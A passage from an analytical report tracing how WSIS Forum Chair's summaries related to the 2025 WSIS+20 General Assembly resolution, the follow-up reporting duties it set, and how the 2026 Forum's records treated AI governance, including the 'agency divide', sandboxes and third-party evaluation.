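Most of this would probably have happened without the Chair, though it looks like a good result for him. The Assembly had already said in 2015 that the Forum should meet every year. ITU had published road maps for its own four action lines in 2024, and Malatsi himself cited them as the model. On the Compact, CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that the need to avoid duplication was discussed throughout the review. States noted in the resolution that the joint road map for WSIS and the Compact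 was in line with earlier ECOSOC recommendations.

Many people were making requests at the same time. ITU's consultation alone drew more than 90 submissions, which went to the Assembly separately. The influence could also have run the other way, since governments that had already settled their positions for New York sent ministers to Geneva to state them, and Malatsi then summarized what they said. A distinctive phrase repeated in the resolution would be better evidence. The Chairs' summaries have several, including "digital diversity", "functional governance" and "WSIS Plus", the Swiss name for a strengthened WSIS framework, but the resolution uses none of these.

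States differed from Malatsi on two points. He wanted the agencies to present their road maps at the Forum, but states sent them to the CSTD, where governments are in charge. He also wanted the Compact to fit in with WSIS, whereas states wrote of coherence between the two and in places asked for WSIS to be adapted to the Compact. ECOSOC moved part of the way back towards the Chair's position in July 2026, when it called the WSIS vision "the foundation" for aligning the two processes.

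The match is weaker on AI. The UN General Assembly shared Malatsi's concern that developing countries were being left out, but proposed more specific remedies than any in the Chair's summary. In paragraph 85, states encouraged partnerships to widen access to open AI models, "open training data and compute". In paragraph 86, they asked a UN working group on AI to map the training that UN agencies already offer and to fill the gaps, partly through a fellowship for government officials. CADE reports that negotiators argued over these plans because some feared they would duplicate existing work.

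States also left out the summary's points about deepfakes, AI-powered cyberattacks and unrepresentative training data, although they promised in general terms to work against the manipulation of information. Malatsi had reported that ministers supported a coordinating role for ITU on emerging technology, but states gave the AI training task to the inter-agency working group.

States went further than the Chair in one respect. In paragraph 13, they recognized that emerging technologies bring "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and that there is a need "to ensure human oversight of technology". Malatsi's summary had left out Abbasi's call for human oversight, so if her idea reached New York, it did so by another route. The demand is common enough that negotiators could have included it without the Forum's prompting.

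### Who has to report now

States set out the follow-up in the last part of the WSIS+20 resolution. The main duties are:

- **The Forum (paragraph 110).** States "call for the Forum to continue to be held on an annual basis".
- **Action lines (paragraph 113).** The facilitators must write "targeted and result-oriented implementation road maps" and report on them to the CSTD in 2027.
- **WSIS and the Compact (paragraph 122).** The UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), which coordinates UN agencies' work on WSIS, must prepare "a joint implementation road map" for the CSTD's 2026 session.
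- **Progress (paragraph 124).** The UN Secretary-General must submit "a biennial report on progress" through the CSTD.
- **The next review (paragraph 127).** The Assembly is to hold "a high-level meeting on the overall review" in 2035.

UNGIS delivered a first version of its road map in time for ECOSOC to take note of it in July 2026. In paragraph 67 of its resolution, ECOSOC "recalls" the Assembly's December request for action line road maps but changes "potential targets" to "measurable targets". Agencies could have met the Assembly's request by discussing what targets might look like, but ECOSOC's wording would require them to produce targets.

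Reporting every two years instead of every year will probably make the Forum's records even less visible. ECOSOC plans to review its resolution every two years from 2028, so the 2026 and 2027 Forums may have to share the amount of space UNCTAD gave the 2025 Forum. ECOSOC partly made up for this by asking the facilitators for a briefing before each yearly CSTD session and UNGIS for an annual update of the joint road map. Agencies could use either to pass on what they heard at the Forum, but nobody has instructed them to do so.

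States gave the Internet Governance Forum a stronger position than the WSIS Forum. They made it permanent, asked it to report to the CSTD every year and called on other bodies, including the WSIS Forum, to take its results into account. Nobody has to take the WSIS Forum's results into account. In paragraph 125, states also named the Internet Governance Forum, the CSTD and the action line facilitators among the contributors to the Assembly's 2027 review of the Compact, but did not name the WSIS Forum. It can still contribute as one of the "relevant stakeholders", a category open to almost everyone.

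### The route to the ITU Council

The records reach the ITU Council, which oversees ITU between its main conferences, fastest and most completely. For example, Switzerland submitted the full text of the 2024 Chair's summary within two days of the Forum, in time for the Council session that opened on 4 June. Council members could therefore read the warning about "governance inflation" and the proposal for a "WSIS Plus" in the Chair's own words.

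The Council didn't have to act on either, because Switzerland sent the summary "for information", which in ITU's procedure means it asked for no decision. The Council also governs only ITU. It can tell the agency how to run its part of the Forum but has no say over how many AI initiatives the rest of the UN starts.

In September 2025, ITU reported on that year's Forum to the Council's working group on WSIS. According to ITU, its Deputy Secretary-General, Tomas Lamanauskas, praised a "forward-looking Chair's Summary" at the meeting. The group also discussed the zero draft there, so the governments represented had both texts while negotiations were still open. If the summary influenced the resolution, this meeting may have contributed more to that influence than the letter to Yang did.

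The Council learned of the Assembly's decisions by the same route. In ITU's *Report on the United Nations General Assembly's overall review* (2026), dated 27 March, Bogdan-Martin told Council members that the Assembly had reaffirmed WSIS as the UN's "guiding and central framework" for inclusive digital development. States had been more careful in paragraph 18 of the resolution, where they called the action lines "the main framework" for putting the summit's own vision into practice.

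## The 2026 records: AI after the 20-year review

The Forum of 6 to 10 July 2026 was the first since the review. It overlapped with the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and with AI for Good, which ran from 7 to 10 July. ITU counted 12,000 participants, in person and online, for the three events together. It gave no separate total for the Forum, so the figure can't be compared with the 11,000 it reported a year earlier.

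According to IISD (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report at the Dialogue and warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the technology. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities. The Dialogue also has its own record, a summary by its co-chairs, for which the United Nations planned to draw on the thematic discussions. This summary is the first place to look for what governments said about AI safety that week.

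ITU's *International efforts on AI and digital tech connect dialogue with action* (2026), a news release of 8 July, promised that the Forum and AI for Good would "build on" the Dialogue. The Chair's summary shows little sign of this. Hendy didn't mention the Dialogue, although his ministry and five UN regional commissions had held a session on it two days earlier. He may have wanted to leave the subject to the co-chairs.

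However, the Dialogue does overlap with the Forum. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, its mandate includes sharing best practices and lessons learned, which is close to the Forum's own mandate. Two years after the Swiss warned of "governance inflation", Chafic Chaya, who moderated the Forum's panel on international cooperation, recorded that duplication and uneven participation were still "significant obstacles".

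### A closing speech of 700 words

Hendy's summary runs to a little over 700 words, less than a quarter of the length of Malatsi's in 2025. He gave five messages:

1. Digital inclusion is the central priority, and a connection is not enough without affordable access, skills, relevant content and safety.
2. AI must serve development.
3. Digital finance can help small businesses, women, young people and neglected communities, given trust, digital literacy and suitable regulation.
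4. Young people should be partners, and policies should reflect their ideas.
5. Women and girls need equal access to connectivity, skills, finance, safe online spaces and leadership.

Under the second message, he said AI can support health, education, agriculture, public services and economic growth. He also called for cooperation on the "AI divide", skills, and local languages and data, and wanted AI to be "safe, trusted, and inclusive".

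The other passages on AI are shorter. Hendy relayed a warning from ministers about access to AI, mentioned "AI policy and ethics" as a panel topic, credited WSIS with keeping pace with AI and hoped for a decade of "responsible AI". He didn't explain what would make AI safe or responsible, or who should ensure that, so a government could take "safe" to mean either Guterres's first priority or a filter on a school chatbot.

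AI is more prominent here than in 2025, when it had no section of its own, but Hendy said less about it. Malatsi had listed deepfakes, AI-powered cyberattacks and fraud, while Hendy named no specific misuse of AI. He came closest to Malatsi's warning about unrepresentative training content in his line about local languages and data. He also dropped Malatsi's appeals to the General Assembly, which had finished its review. To his credit, he never claimed a "consensus", though "ministers were clear" partly implies one.

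Speakers did discuss the threats missing from the closing speech. Timea Suto of the International Chamber of Commerce, who moderated the cybersecurity panel, reported that AI can strengthen defences and create new kinds of attack. The panellists wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to develop safeguards together and to promote the responsible development of "advanced AI systems".

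### The panel on AI policy

The panel on AI policy had half an hour on the afternoon of 8 July, according to ITU's *Leaders TalkX* (2026). Its moderator, Nandini Chami, covered a good deal in her one-page summary, which ITU published with those of the other moderators. Apart from an opening reference to the UN Secretary-General, she didn't attribute points to speakers, so readers can't tell whether an idea came from a minister or a company.

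Her most useful idea is the "agency divide". It separates countries that can adapt AI to local needs, evaluate its risks, protect rights, develop their own solutions and "retain public value" from those left "just using AI". This differs from an ordinary gap in access, because a country could give every citizen a chatbot and still be unable to check or change it. For example, a health ministry that can't test medical AI for clinical bias has to trust the seller. According to ITU's *Daily Highlights* (2026), participants at an e-health meeting led by the World Health Organization heard that medical AI may be biased in this way unless its training data comes from the region where doctors will use it.

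One of several remedies Chami recorded was for countries to connect their "laboratories, data spaces, open models, evaluation facilities and talent networks", especially to benefit smaller economies. Sharing evaluation facilities makes sense because testing a model takes computing power and specialists that a small regulator may not need all year. She didn't say who would pay for the facilities or whether developers would have to submit their models to them.

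Another remedy was national sandboxes, where developers try out high-risk AI before its general release. Chami supports them because regulators learn from them how to set effective guardrails. Tara Harris's panel on access to knowledge also wanted sandboxes, but to spare local innovators and charities the "compliance burdens designed for large telecoms". The same sandbox might serve both purposes, but a government that says it supports "AI sandboxes" could be promising either more or less scrutiny.

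On the panel about emerging technology, Namibia made a stronger demand. It called for third-party evaluation, monitoring and auditing before release, with attention to cybersecurity, misuse and bias. This is closer to safety testing, as the term is used in debates about advanced AI, than anything in the Chairs' summaries of 2024 and 2025. Hendy didn't pass the demand on. On the closing panel, Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested a milder measure: technical standards that help AI developers give the businesses using their systems the information they need, so that those businesses rely less on the "honour system".

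Chami called the governance of AI agents a "frontier issue" and recorded a worry that agents could fragment the global internet. She didn't explain how, but it could happen if, for example, each company's agents worked only with that company's services. She didn't mention that an agent might do something its user never asked for. For further discussion, she pointed to the policy labs of the Internet Governance Forum, not to the Global Dialogue, which had closed the day before her panel.

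### Whether AI can outpace people

Chami's summary opens with the question of how to govern AI "before technology outpaces us". In the same ITU file, Sajith Wijesuriya reports the opposite view from Mubaraka Ibrahim, the chief AI officer of Emirates Health Services. She told the panel on skills that neither AI nor other emerging technologies can outpace human intellect, "because humans created the technology". She added that regulation, governance and monitoring could handle new challenges as long as technology development remained centred on the human good.

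Her reason is weak, because people also created chess programs and no one can beat the best of them. Her second claim is easier to defend because it comes with a condition, but the condition assumes most of what the AI policy panel was worried about. The two panels also used "outpace" differently. Ibrahim was comparing AI with human intelligence, while Chami's panel was discussing whether governments can act in time, which they could fail to do even if the technology were much less intelligent than their officials.

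Speakers also disagreed about whether poorer countries should build AI or mainly buy it, a question that matters more for a national budget. Chami said developing countries must help shape the models, standards and markets and "cannot be merely consumers of AI". Oman argued that emerging economies need not compete with the leading developers, since there is also value in energy, data, skills and applications. Nele Leosk, drawing on Estonia's experience, said most countries are users and buyers and should choose tools that suit them.

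Lithuania has invested in both basic infrastructure and AI. It first moved 99 government server rooms into central data centres, which cut operating costs by 30%. It is now putting €25 million into Lithuanian-language AI resources and plans a €130 million AI supercomputing facility. Business use of AI rose from 4.5% in 2021 to 21.3% in 2025. Because Lithuania is an EU member, its approach may suit Estonia better than Namibia.

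ITU printed these views in one file without trying to reconcile them. This is a strength of the moderators' summaries, but it means that "the WSIS Forum concluded" is almost never an accurate way to cite them. For example, the file contains arguments both for and against funding a national AI model. Where the moderator names the speaker, "Oman argued" or "Ibrahim said" is safe. Chami's points need to be cited under her name, since no one else is named as making them.

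### Two accounts of the ministers' meeting

Eight of the 78 ministers and deputies at the Forum met for two hours on the morning of 9 July, in a session that ITU's *Ministerial Roundtable* (2026) lists as "Ministers only". ITU and Hendy both described the meeting afterwards. Their accounts agree on much of it, including the line that success means "lives improved" rather than technology deployed, and differ most on what worried the ministers.

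| Subject | ITU's outcomes page | Hendy's summary |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | A "structural divide" | "the potential of growing AI accessibility gap" |
| The cause | AI infrastructure funding "concentrates in a few large private firms" | None given |
| National AI | "growing momentum behind sovereign AI models and local-language datasets" | Not mentioned |
| ITU's role | "a trusted platform" | Not mentioned |
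| Remedies | Blended finance, shared computing power and investment in underserved communities | The same |

In ITU's version, a small group of companies causes the divide. Hendy describes the gap only as a possibility and holds no one responsible for it. His word "accessibility" adds to the confusion because it often refers to access for people with disabilities, though he probably meant access to AI in general.

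Concentration and lack of access call for different policies. A government worried about concentration might turn to competition law or publicly owned data centres, while one worried about access could buy more AI, possibly from the same few firms. The remedies in both accounts suit an access problem better. Blended finance, for instance, uses public or charitable money to attract private investors, so it could leave the large firms as strong as before.

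ITU's daily report for 9 July already contains the passage on the roundtable, almost word for word. Whoever drafted Hendy's speech for the next day had probably seen that text or a common source, and either removed the companies or worked from a version without them. Egypt might have had diplomatic reasons for leaving them out, or the drafter might have been short of space. The speech also leaves out the praise for ITU, so the omission did not benefit ITU.

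By the closing day, ITU had changed the warning again, attributing it to "leaders" instead of ministers and replacing "structural divide" with "widening AI divide". In the next sentence, ITU described a digital investment gap of $2.66 trillion as "met by early pledges", including $50 billion from Microsoft for AI in the Global South. Microsoft's pledge would cover less than 2% of the gap, and the company is presumably one of the large firms the ministers had in mind.

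The communication rights organization WACC reprinted this last version in *World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum 2026* (2026), crediting the ITU secretariat. The text includes ITU's "takeaways" from the Chair's summary, so a reader who cites it for Hendy's views is citing ITU's summary of that document.

A third account, Vatican City State's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Is Never Purely a Technical Matter* (2026), stresses the roundtable's attention to AI governance, showing that each participant can come away with a different main point.

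Anyone writing about the concentration of AI funding can still cite ITU's account as a report of what some of eight ministers said. Hendy's summary doesn't support the claim about companies.

### Which records are out

The executive brief should contain the fuller record of the roundtable. On 25 July 2026, ITU still marked both the brief and the Forum outcome document "Available Soon". The 2025 brief was online by 26 July 2025, so the new one was not yet unusually late. It is unconfirmed whether ITU has published either document since then.

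The Chair's summary, the moderators' summaries and the reports on individual sessions are out. By early December, the session reports on ITU's page included one from the Council of Europe on tools for making AI safe and another on who should certify AI that moves about in the physical world. ITU was by then announcing the next Forum for 21 to 25 June 2027.

Other findings are on the organizers' own websites. WACC's session on communities in the Global South isn't on ITU's list, but WACC published the results itself, and they are blunter than the official summaries. One point for discussion was that the "Minority World", meaning rich countries, will have to "relinquish its grip" on digital technology.

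Without the executive brief, readers can't check Chami's summary against the speakers' own statements, as they could for the 2025 ethics panel. They can't yet trace the "agency divide" to a speaker or see what that speaker wanted done about it.

### What goes to the CSTD in 2027

Hendy said that the action line facilitators were developing road maps and "measurable indicators" and would report the outcomes to the CSTD in 2027, as the WSIS+20 resolution requires. The facilitators discussed the road maps on the first day of the Forum, in a meeting that ITU describes as closed. Hendy did not announce that his own summary would go to the CSTD.

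APNIC's *WSIS Forum 2026* (2026), a September article from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reports that the CSTD wants future reports to contain evidence of implementation, an analysis of gaps and unmet needs, policy recommendations, and targets or other measures. It adds that UN agencies are building a single resource that shows who is doing what under each action line. Several speakers at the Forum thought the broadest commitments, such as C1 on the role of governments and others, would need to be split up before anyone could measure them.

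Since AI has no action line of its own, it will reach the CSTD only where an agency includes it in a road map for another action line. The choice of indicator will then matter a lot. AI use is the easiest thing to count, as Lithuania did with its businesses, but a country could score well on use and still be on the wrong side of Chami's divide. An indicator of a country's agency over AI would have to show something harder to measure, such as whether a national regulator can test an AI system before a hospital buys it.
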